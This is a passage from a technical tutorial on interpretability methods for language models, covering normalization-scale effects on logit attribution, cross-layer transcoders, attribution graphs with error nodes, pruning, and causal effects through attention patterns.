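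The entropy neurons explain only part of this overconfidence. Entropy was about 12% lower in the model without LayerNorm than in the original model, a drop roughly four times as large as the one from disabling the three neurons in the original. Fine-tuning may account for some of the difference, since the 12% is measured against the original model rather than the fine-tuned control. In GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy from 2.396 to 2.358, while fine-tuning without LayerNorm lowered it only to 2.381. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other causes contribute to the overconfidence. They also report that disabling the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models, though they describe the direction inconsistently.

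### Dilution by a growing stream

Every component can change the length of the residual stream by adding to it, and entropy neurons are an extreme case. In most models the stream gets longer with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found that in GPT-2 XL its length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it nearly five times as long over those 36 layers. If an early layer writes a vector and later layers don't change it, the vector's size relative to the stream falls to about a fifth of what it was.

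Some growth follows from addition alone. If $L$ layers write independent vectors of length 1, the sum has a typical length of $\sqrt{L}$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this argument to show that the next layer must write a vector of about that length to have a comparable influence, and it observes these growing outputs in practice. But Heimersheim and Turner calculated that uncorrelated additions would produce far less growth than they saw. They found that the attention layers' output weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so training has built part of the growth into the weights.

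Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation, which they present as a guess, is that overshadowing old information is easier than deleting it. To delete a vector, a later layer must write the vector's exact negative, but the layer reads only the normalized stream, from which the vector's length is hard to recover. Deletion does happen, as the erased head in GELU-4L shows, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the stream gets shorter in places.

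Dilution also affects late layers. *SiameseNorm* (2026) points out that each block receives a normalized input but adds its output to a residual stream whose norm grows with depth, so deeper blocks have less relative influence unless their outputs grow too.

Attributions computed with a frozen normalization scale include the effect of dilution but don't assign it to any component. DLA divides an early head's output by the full final scale, so the head's share is already small, but the components that made the scale large get no negative attribution for shrinking that share. The same applies to every edge in an attribution graph, because each edge weight includes the frozen scale of the layer where the edge ends.

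A component that changes the normalization scale can affect which later features activate, as well as the model's confidence. Suppose an early feature contributes 6 to the input of a later feature, which activates only if its normalized input exceeds 1. With a scale of 4, the normalized input is 1.5 and the later feature activates. If a component in a middle layer doubles the length of the residual stream, the scale becomes 8, the normalized input falls to 0.75, and the feature stays off. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it shows neither the suppressed feature nor the component that suppressed it. If the scale had risen only to 5, the feature would still activate, and the graph would show an edge of 1.2 from the early feature but no edge from the component that reduced it from 1.5.

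### How far the GPT-2 results carry over

The algebra applies to any model that normalizes the stream before the unembedding, whether with LayerNorm or with RMSNorm, as in LLaMA2 7B. The effect sizes are much less certain. Stolfo and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the scale's role varied by a factor of two or more between families. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm only from GPT-2 models, where performance dropped little, but it may drop more in newer models.

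*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected entropy neurons by their weights and found largely the same ones before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. It concluded that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because similar weights don't imply a similar effect. Baroni and colleagues' models kept the same entropy neurons after these had lost all their effect. Ablating the neurons in both versions would be a better test.

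Newer designs also change how the stream grows. According to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), normalizing only the layers' inputs lets the stream grow without limit. In *Peri-LN* (2025), normalizing each block's output as well kept the growth moderate. Dilution should be weaker in models that normalize both.

Some recent models no longer form the residual stream as a plain sum. In Kimi K3, which has 93 layers in eight groups, each attention or MLP part reads a weighted mix of the embedding, the finished groups' outputs and the current group's partial sum. The weights come from a softmax, as in an attention pattern, but over depth instead of position. This design is known as attention residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examines Kimi K3's weights in detail, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with the same kind of design.

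Kimi K3 also applies such weights just before its output, so DLA needs an extra factor. If a component with output $c$ belongs to group $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is that group's weight in the final mix, the share becomes

$$\text{share} = \frac{\alpha_b\,(w\cdot c)}{s}$$

The analyst also has to freeze the weight $\alpha_b$, and removing the component can change it. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives equations for attention residuals in which the model normalizes the vectors to compute the weights but mixes them at their original lengths. A long output vector can therefore still raise the normalization scale, and entropy neurons remain possible in such models.

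### Testing for scale effects

Because the sizes differ so much between models, anyone who reports a DLA should measure the scale effects in the model at hand:

1. For each component, compute the scale with its output removed and divide it by the original scale, $s(r-c)/s(r)$. A ratio well below 1 means that the component lengthens the stream considerably. Leave the first token out of any averages, because the stream there can be extremely long. In GPT-2 medium it is nearly ten times as long as at other positions.
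2. Shortlist the components whose ratios are furthest from 1. For neurons in the last MLP, add those with large output weights and a low variance over the vocabulary. Include some randomly chosen components for comparison.
3. Ablate each component twice, once with the scale free and once with it frozen at its original value. Setting the output to its average tests what the component does on this prompt in particular, while setting it to zero also removes any constant contribution.
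4. Measure the entropy and the loss as well as the target logit.
5. Report the effect with the scale frozen, the effect with it free, and the difference between them as a separate scale effect. Keep the signs.

For a component in the last MLP, step 3 requires only the saved stream. For an earlier component, it requires rerunning the later layers in both cases, with attention and the MLPs responding as usual. Freezing only the final scale isolates the effect on confidence at the output. Freezing the scales of all later layers also captures dilution inside the model.

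Step 4 matters because logit differences, usually the better target for DLA, are poor at detecting entropy neurons. If two logits differ by 0.1 and all logits shrink by a fifth, the difference changes by only 0.02, even though the whole distribution has become flatter.

The signs in step 5 matter because a ratio of absolute effects can hide a reversal. The component (1, 3) from the earlier example has a frozen share of 0.20 and a direct effect of −0.29. Stolfo and colleagues use one minus the ratio of the frozen effect to the free effect. Calculated from absolute values, this would be 0.31, which suggests a modest contribution from the scale even though the scale reverses the sign of the effect.

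Scale effects also don't add up across components, so it helps to ablate suspected groups together. Suppose two neurons each write a vector of the same length as the rest of the stream, at right angles to it and to each other. Removing either one raises all the logits by 22%, but removing both raises them by 73%, which is more than the two separate effects combined.

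## Building an attribution graph and reading its error nodes

DLA can show that a late MLP raised the logit of "basketball", but not which words in the prompt caused that increase. An attribution graph can show which words did, because it applies the same kind of additive split to every intermediate feature.

### Precursors

An MLP is hard to trace through because its response to one input depends on all its other inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing each MLP with a transcoder. A feature reads the stream through its encoder vector and writes back a multiple of its decoder vector. If an earlier feature has activation $z$ and a later feature reads the stream at the same token, the earlier one contributes

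$$z\,\left(f_{\text{dec}} \cdot f'_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

to the later one's input. The dot product comes from the weights alone and is the same for every prompt, while $z$ depends on the prompt. (The formula leaves out the division by the normalization scale.) Sparse autoencoders, an older kind of dictionary, split the activations at one point in the model into features but don't imitate the MLP. An attribution between their features has to use the MLP's own gradient, which changes from prompt to prompt.

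Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied by the head's attention weight on the prompt and by its OV matrices to trace a contribution from another token. They then worked backwards from a feature of interest, keeping only the largest contributions at each step.

A month earlier, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had inserted sparse autoencoders and transcoders into GPT-2 small to obtain a graph that is strictly linear with respect to the OV and MLP circuits. The paper used the graph to study how the model handles brackets, repeated text, and sentences like the one about John and Mary.

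Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of Dunefsky and colleagues' method but added cross-layer transcoders and error nodes, and pruned the graph as a whole instead of one step at a time.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for one token, and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) computes the activations of the layer's features as

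$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP's output adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features.

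The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for the open model Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion one.

Cross-layer writing makes graphs easier to read because it shortens their paths. As the residual stream grows, a model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. With per-layer transcoders, each round of amplification adds another node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, while the CLT represents them all with features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from token to logit is 2.3 steps with a CLT and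 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

But the model may not use the shorter chain. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. If the real model does this too, the CLT graph does not show it.

### The local replacement model

If the CLT replaces the MLPs and the model runs without error correction, errors build up. Each layer receives a slightly wrong residual stream, which the CLT wasn't trained on, and adds its own error. This model's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts.

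Attribution graphs use the local replacement model, which keeps the attention patterns and normalization scales of the original run. This model also adds the constant error $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ to the transcoder's output at each layer and token position.

These changes make every activation and logit match the original exactly, but this doesn't show that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would also produce an exact match, because the error constants would then equal the full MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

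The features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left.

### Edge weights

A graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian $J_{\ell}$, a matrix of derivatives, describes how a change in the stream at the source's position after layer $\ell$ changes the stream where $t$ reads it. Stop-gradients hold the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs constant. What remains is linear, so the derivative is exact for changes of any size.

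With the MLP outputs held constant, information can travel only through residual connections and attention heads. The Jacobian is a sum over all such paths:

$$J = \sum_{p} \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \text{the product of the steps along path } p$$

A residual step leaves the vector and its position unchanged. A step through head $h$ from position $j$ to position $i$ multiplies the vector by $A^{h}_{ij} W_O W_V$. Each read from the residual stream also divides the vector by a normalization scale, which Ameisen and colleagues' path formula doesn't show.

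For example, suppose a feature on an earlier word has activation 4, and a single head connects that word to the target's position with an attention weight of 0.5. The feature's decoder vector, after passing through the head's value and output matrices, has a dot product of 1.2 with the target's encoder vector. The normalization scale is 2 at the head's input and 3 at the input to the target's MLP. The edge is then $4 \times 0.5 \times 1.2 / (2 \times 3) = 0.4$. The graph has no edges for the influence of earlier nodes on the attention weight or the two scales.

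The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues print this formula with the bare weight $w_{s\to t}$ in place of $A_{s\to t}$, which would leave out the source's activation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give the version above in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. Any bias terms in the model or the transcoder add a constant. *DifFRACT* combines all such constants into one number per target and subtracts it from the pre-activation before comparing the result with the sum of the edges.

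Since the sum gives the pre-activation, the analyst can also use it to explain why a feature stayed off, by computing the edges into that feature and looking for negative ones. With millions of inactive features, it is hard to know which to examine. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at the features active on at least one of the two.

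An edge from a feature to a logit contains the feature's ordinary DLA share plus what later heads copy from the feature to the final position. Edge weights are attributions computed with attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, though papers often call them direct effects.

### Computing the graph

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure as they applied it to Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders:

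1. Run the model on the prompt. Save the embeddings, the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, and each MLP's input and output.
2. Apply the transcoders to the saved MLP inputs. List the active features, and subtract each reconstruction from the real MLP output to get the error vectors.
3. Choose the output tokens to explain. Hanna and Ameisen take the smallest set that covers 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. As the target vector they use the token's unembedding row minus the average row, which removes whatever raises all logits equally.
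4. Insert the target's vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads the stream, and run a backward pass with the stop-gradients in place.
5. At each place where a source writes, take the dot product of the gradient and what the source wrote. For a feature, this is its activation times its decoder vector. For a token or an error node, it is the embedding or the error vector.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the features as targets. Hanna and Ameisen stop at the 7,500 most influential ones.
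7. Check that each target's edges, plus the constant from any biases, add up to its pre-activation.

One backward pass gives all the edges into a target, so the compute needed grows with the number of targets. Hanna and Ameisen run the whole procedure in seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and in a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

The open-source library circuit-tracer carries out these steps, displays the graphs, and lets users change a feature's activation and rerun the model. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

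A typical result is the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that each promote a particular letter in the right place. Those feed into features that promote "DAG" and raise its logit. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

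### Pruning, and edges that cancel

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to one. Call the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$, with targets as rows and sources as columns. The influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them, where a path's strength is the product of its edges:

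$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The pruning method ranks nodes by their influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability. By default, it keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

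For another acronym prompt, they published graphs at four settings. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. Pruned nodes count as unexplained.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

After pruning, a feature's remaining edges no longer add up to its pre-activation, so checking the sum requires the full graph.

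When influence is computed from absolute values, an edge can get a small share even if it is large relative to the feature's pre-activation. Suppose a feature has three incoming edges of +5, −4.5 and +0.5, so its pre-activation is 1. Their shares of the influence are 50%, 45% and 5%. The third edge supplies half of the pre-activation, but pruning would remove it first.

The ranking makes sense if we remove the sources one at a time. Removing the first lowers the pre-activation to −4 and switches the feature off. Removing the second raises it to 5.5, and removing the third lowers it only to 0.5. But if the first two sources both depend entirely on the same word in the prompt, removing that word removes both, and the pre-activation falls by just 0.5, although the word accounts for 95% of the influence. High influence can therefore mean a large effect or two large effects that cancel, and it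 never shows whether a node raises or lowers the logit.

Recovering the sign of a source's contribution requires the signed weights $w_{s\to t} = A_{s\to t}/a_s$. The source's net contribution in the frozen model is the product of these weights along each path, summed over all paths and multiplied by the source's activation, provided that no feature crosses its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. This avoids crediting opposed pairs twice but removes all inhibition from the ranking.

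Merging nodes can create the reverse problem. *DifFRACT* sums a feature's signed contributions over all image positions to make its graphs smaller. The total stays exact, but a feature that contributes +3 in one part of the image and −3 in another ends up with an edge of zero. An analyst can detect this cancellation by checking for a large gap between the signed sum and the sum of absolute values.

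### The same frozen quantities in image models

Yang and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B-it, which answers questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, which a transformer processes together with the text. They froze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on the given image and prompt, and made each MLP's reconstruction error a separate node. The edge formula is the same as for text, with a single decoder vector per feature because the transcoders are per-layer.

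*DifFRACT* applies the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that generates an image by removing noise over several steps. Text and image tokens have separate MLPs but share attention layers. The graphs hold the attention probabilities and every LayerNorm denominator constant, and they include cached transcoder errors.

An attribution graph for a diffusion model must also hold the denoising step constant, because the step determines factors that scale each layer's input and output. Each graph is therefore valid for only one step. The image from earlier steps enters the graph as an input, with no edges back to the computations that produced it.

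In both kinds of model, frozen attention carries information between image and text, so a graph can show that a word's features contributed to a patch of the image.

### What an error node cuts off

The real error depends on the MLP's input as much as the reconstruction does, so holding the error constant can remove a large part of a source's effect.

Consider one MLP output, measured in the direction that a later feature reads. On the prompt it is 1.0, of which the transcoder reproduces 0.7 and the error node supplies 0.3. When the analyst removes some earlier source and reruns the model, the MLP output falls to 0.1, while the transcoder's reconstruction falls to 0.2. The true effect of the source is 0.9. In the graph, the error stays at 0.3, so the output falls only to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the effect is 0.5. The missing 0.4 passes through the error, which really goes from 0.3 to −0.1. In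 general,

$$\text{true effect} = \underbrace{\hat{y} - \hat{y}'}_{\text{in the graph}} + \underbrace{e - e'}_{\text{cut off}}$$

where the primes mark values after the removal.

In this example, the frozen attribution has the right direction but is smaller than the effect of removing the source. Other numbers can produce each of the three kinds of disagreement between a frozen attribution and the effect of removal. Each row of the table starts from an output of 1.0 and removes a different source.

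| MLP output after removal | Transcoder after removal | True effect | Effect in the graph | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | effect understated |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | missed effect |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | credit without difference |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | reversed sign |

The missed effect is the most natural of the three. It occurs when the MLP responds to something that the transcoder has no feature for. The other two require the transcoder to respond to a source in a way the MLP doesn't.

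The graph omits the effect a source has through error nodes, but we can measure it with one more run per source. In that run, we remove the source, keep the attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, and let the real MLPs respond. At each layer, we apply the transcoder to the new MLP inputs, compute the new error, and subtract it from the old one. The dot product of this difference with the target's saved gradient is the source's effect on the target through that layer's error node. If it is large, the graph should include an edge from the source to the error node, even though nobody can interpret what the error represents.

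For some prompts, almost all the nodes are error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, for malware that searches for passwords. The model refused, and refusal-related features were active at the start of its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They point out that the transcoder performs worse on text like this, which is unlike the usual training data. This limits the use of attribution graphs in safety work, where unusual inputs are often the most important to explain.

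### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLTs have a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are squared errors, as in the training loss, their square roots give the relative lengths of the error vectors, about 34% and 47%. A typical error vector in Haiku would then be almost half as long as the MLP output.

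A large error vector doesn't matter if it has no effect on later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compute two scores for the graph itself, using the influence matrix from the pruning step. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions of both scores for a graph with a single target logit $t$.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logit that comes from prompt tokens along paths that contain no error node:

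$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,u}$$

Every path back from the logit ends at either a token or an error node, so any influence that doesn't come from tokens comes from error nodes.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ with inputs, $f_v$ is the share of its input that comes from tokens and features. The score averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the logit:

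$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The logit itself counts with a weight of one.

Suppose a logit gets 70% of its input from a feature, 10% directly from a token and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the completeness score is (0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) / 1.7 = 0.68. The completeness score counts a well-explained step even if the step before it is unexplained, whereas the replacement score counts only paths that are explained all the way back to a token.

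Long chains therefore lower the replacement score. If 80% of the input is free of errors at each step, a chain of two steps keeps 64% and a chain of four keeps 41%. This probably explains most of the difference in replacement score between the two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph has a completeness of 0.80 and the per-layer graph 0.78, but their replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37.

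A CLT can raise the replacement score by skipping steps that the real model takes. A higher score shows that more of the graph consists of features, but those features may not reproduce the model's own chain of computation.

The scores have two more weaknesses. They use absolute values, so large error contributions that cancel each other lower the scores as much as errors that add up. They are also computed from the frozen graph, in which errors stay fixed when other nodes change. In the example where the MLP output fell from 1.0 to 0.1, the error node supplied only 30% of the output on the prompt but accounted for 44% of the source's true effect.

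Averages over a whole graph can also hide a large contribution from error nodes in the chain of features that a claim relies on. Anyone who claims that a word caused an output through certain features should report what share of each feature's input comes from error nodes. If that share is large for any of them, the evidence for the chain is weak at that feature, whatever the overall score.

### Better reconstruction and better replacement

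In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of training a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, which differ in how they limit the number of active features. JumpReLU uses a penalty during training. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, and Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards. The researchers measured the share of the MLP outputs' variance that each CLT fails to reproduce and scored attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts.

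| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the best result in all three quality columns. JumpReLU comes second on both graph scores despite having by far the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to JumpReLU having more active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Scores are therefore comparable only between transcoders with similar numbers of active features. The smallest differences in the table, such as 0.577 against 0.578, are too small to mean anything with 100 prompts.

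The error also varies widely between layers. With ten features in every layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK gave the middle layers more features but lowered their error by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. So error nodes are probably largest in the middle of the model, where the more abstract features tend to be. These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text, because Zhuo and colleagues discarded them in both training and evaluation.

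Doubling the number of features in the dictionary lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, although the experiments covered only a fourfold range.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a wider gap between reconstruction and replacement. They use "replacement" to mean how closely the freely running model's predictions match the original's, measured by KL divergence. They class the replacement score above as a measure of reconstruction. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, usually 32 to 128, and passed the result through a trained linear map.

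Across several model families, these pruned neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much worse than transcoders did, but the resulting models' predictions were closer to the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, and transcoders usually are not. It still shows that a small reconstruction error does not reliably indicate that a replacement preserves the model's behavior.

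Their most worrying result for attribution graphs is that the transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how its output changes when its input changes, has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real MLP's Jacobian in Gemma 3 4B. A similarity of 1 would mean the same pattern of responses. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian therefore captures only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the squared size of the MLP's. The rest of the response is in the error, which the graph holds constant.

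In the example with an output of 1.0, the transcoder may therefore account for 0.7 of the output and still give a poor estimate of how much the output would change if the input changed. The figure probably exaggerates the problem in practice, because the cosine weights every possible change of the input equally. Removing a feature or a word changes the input in particular directions, and the transcoder may respond more accurately to those. Perturbation tests can measure these responses one by one.

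Nearly all of the similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. On their own, these neuron features matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, while the remaining features reached a similarity of only about 0.05. Neuron features were rare in early layers but made up more than half of all feature activations in late layers of most of the transcoders tested. Edges through neuron features are probably more trustworthy. An analyst can identify these features by comparing each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with those of the MLP's neurons.

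The evidence is weaker for CLTs. In two small open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the original model's computation. But a feature could combine many neurons faithfully without resembling any one of them, so the mismatch is only suspected.

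They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a pair with about 256,000 features per transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only 8% of the features in one transcoder had a close match in the other, and these accounted for about 20% of activations. Two graphs of the same model and prompt could therefore have largely different nodes in that layer. If a second transcoder is available, it is worth building a graph with each and relying mainly on the chains that appear in both.

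## Recognizing causes that act through queries and keys

An attribution graph includes error nodes, so an analyst can see how much of a feature's input they supply, but it doesn't show effects that act through attention patterns. These missing effects don't lower the replacement and completeness scores either, because both scores measure shares of the edges in the graph.

### The value part and the pattern part

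Take one attention head and one later feature or logit that reads its output. For that reader, the content of each position $j$ comes down to a single number $v_j$, the amount the head would contribute if it attended only to that position. Call this the position's value. If $p_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, the head contributes $\sum_j p_j v_j$. Now remove some earlier feature, and let primes mark the weights and values that result. The change in the head's contribution splits exactly in two:

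$$\sum_j p_j v_j-\sum_j p'_j v'_j \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_j p_j\,(v_j-v'_j)}_{\text{value part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j (p_j-p'_j)\,v'_j}_{\text{pattern part}}$$

The value part is the change in what the head copies, calculated with its attention weights from the prompt. The pattern part is the change in where the head attends, calculated with the values after the removal. An attribution graph keeps the value part and omits the pattern part. In a model with many layers, the removal can also change a position's value by redirecting an earlier head, and the graph omits that effect too.

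Attention weights sum to one, so any weight that one position loses goes to the others. With only two positions, A and B, the pattern part is therefore $(p_A-p'_A)(v'_A-v'_B)$. It is large only if the removal moves a lot of weight and the two positions have different values. The weight on A depends on its lead $\Delta$, the amount by which A's attention score exceeds B's:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

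Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, A with value 1 and B with value 0. A feature at A raises A's attention score from 0 to 2 but contributes nothing to A's value. B's score is 0. With the feature present, A gets a weight of 0.88, so the head contributes 0.88. Without it, both numbers are 0.5. Removing the feature therefore lowers the output by 0.38, but attribution with a frozen attention pattern gives all the credit to whatever supplied A's value and none to the feature.

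The 2 in this example comes from multiplying a feature in A's key by a matching feature in the current position's query. Removing the query feature would therefore also lower the output by 0.38, and the graph assigns it no attribution through this head either.

Attention depends only on the differences between positions' scores. A feature that added 2 to the scores of both A and B would have no effect. A feature that lowered B's score by 2 would have the same effect as the feature at A, even though the head copies nothing useful from B. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) base a method for tracing attention on these score differences.

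The table adds two cases in which the feature changes both A's value and A's score. B's score is 0 throughout, and the figures are rounded.

| What the feature does | B's value | Weight on A, with and without | Output, with and without | Value part (frozen credit) | Pattern part | Effect of removal | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to A's score; A's value is 1 either way | 0 | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | missed effect |
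| Supplies A's value of 1 and lifts A's score from −6 to 6 | 1 | 0.998, 0.002 | 1, 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.995 | 0.002 | credit without difference |
| Raises A's value from 2 to 3 but cuts A's score from 3 to 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.95 | 1.50, 1.91 | 0.50 | −0.91 | −0.41 | reversed sign |

The feature that supplies A's value of 1 gets credit for almost the whole output, but removing it barely changes the output because the head switches to B, which holds the same value. This could happen when a text states the same fact twice. In another case, a feature raises A's value from 2 to 3 but also roughly halves the head's attention to A. The lost attention lowers the output more than the higher value raises it, so removing the feature raises the output, even though the graph shows the feature as helpful.

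Trained models show a related kind of compensation between heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) changed what selected heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to. They had to alter roughly 3–10% of the heads to get the effect they wanted on the output, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts attending to it.

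Removing features one at a time can also miss causes when a head attends almost entirely to one position. Suppose two key features each add 5 to position A's lead in attention score, giving A an attention weight of 0.99995. Removing either feature still leaves a weight of 0.993, but removing both lowers it to 0.5.

### What the graphs leave out on three prompts

Ameisen and colleagues describe three prompts for which they believe attention patterns are part of the explanation. The evidence is much stronger for two of these prompts than for the third.

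The best-understood example is the "Aunt Sally" text, which ends after a second "Aunt". The graph has direct edges from features for the word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit, but it doesn't show the role of the first "Aunt".

In small attention-only models, researchers know in detail how that word has its effect. One head copies information about "Aunt" into the position of the next word, "Sally". At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to "Sally" because that position carries the copied information. The copied information enters the later head's key and the second "Aunt" enters its query, so both belong to the pattern part. A feature that acts only through keys has no path to the logit in a frozen graph, so pruning removes it and the edges that lead into it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain this behavior and that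 their own might therefore count as a regression here. Kamath and colleagues later confirmed the role of keys in Haiku, where removing "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys alone made the model predict generic aunt names.

The multiple-choice prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from a feature active on the text following "(b)", a direct path from the letter itself, and some features that promote saying "B". The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which is the step most people would want explained. It is also consistent with a model that always chooses the second option.

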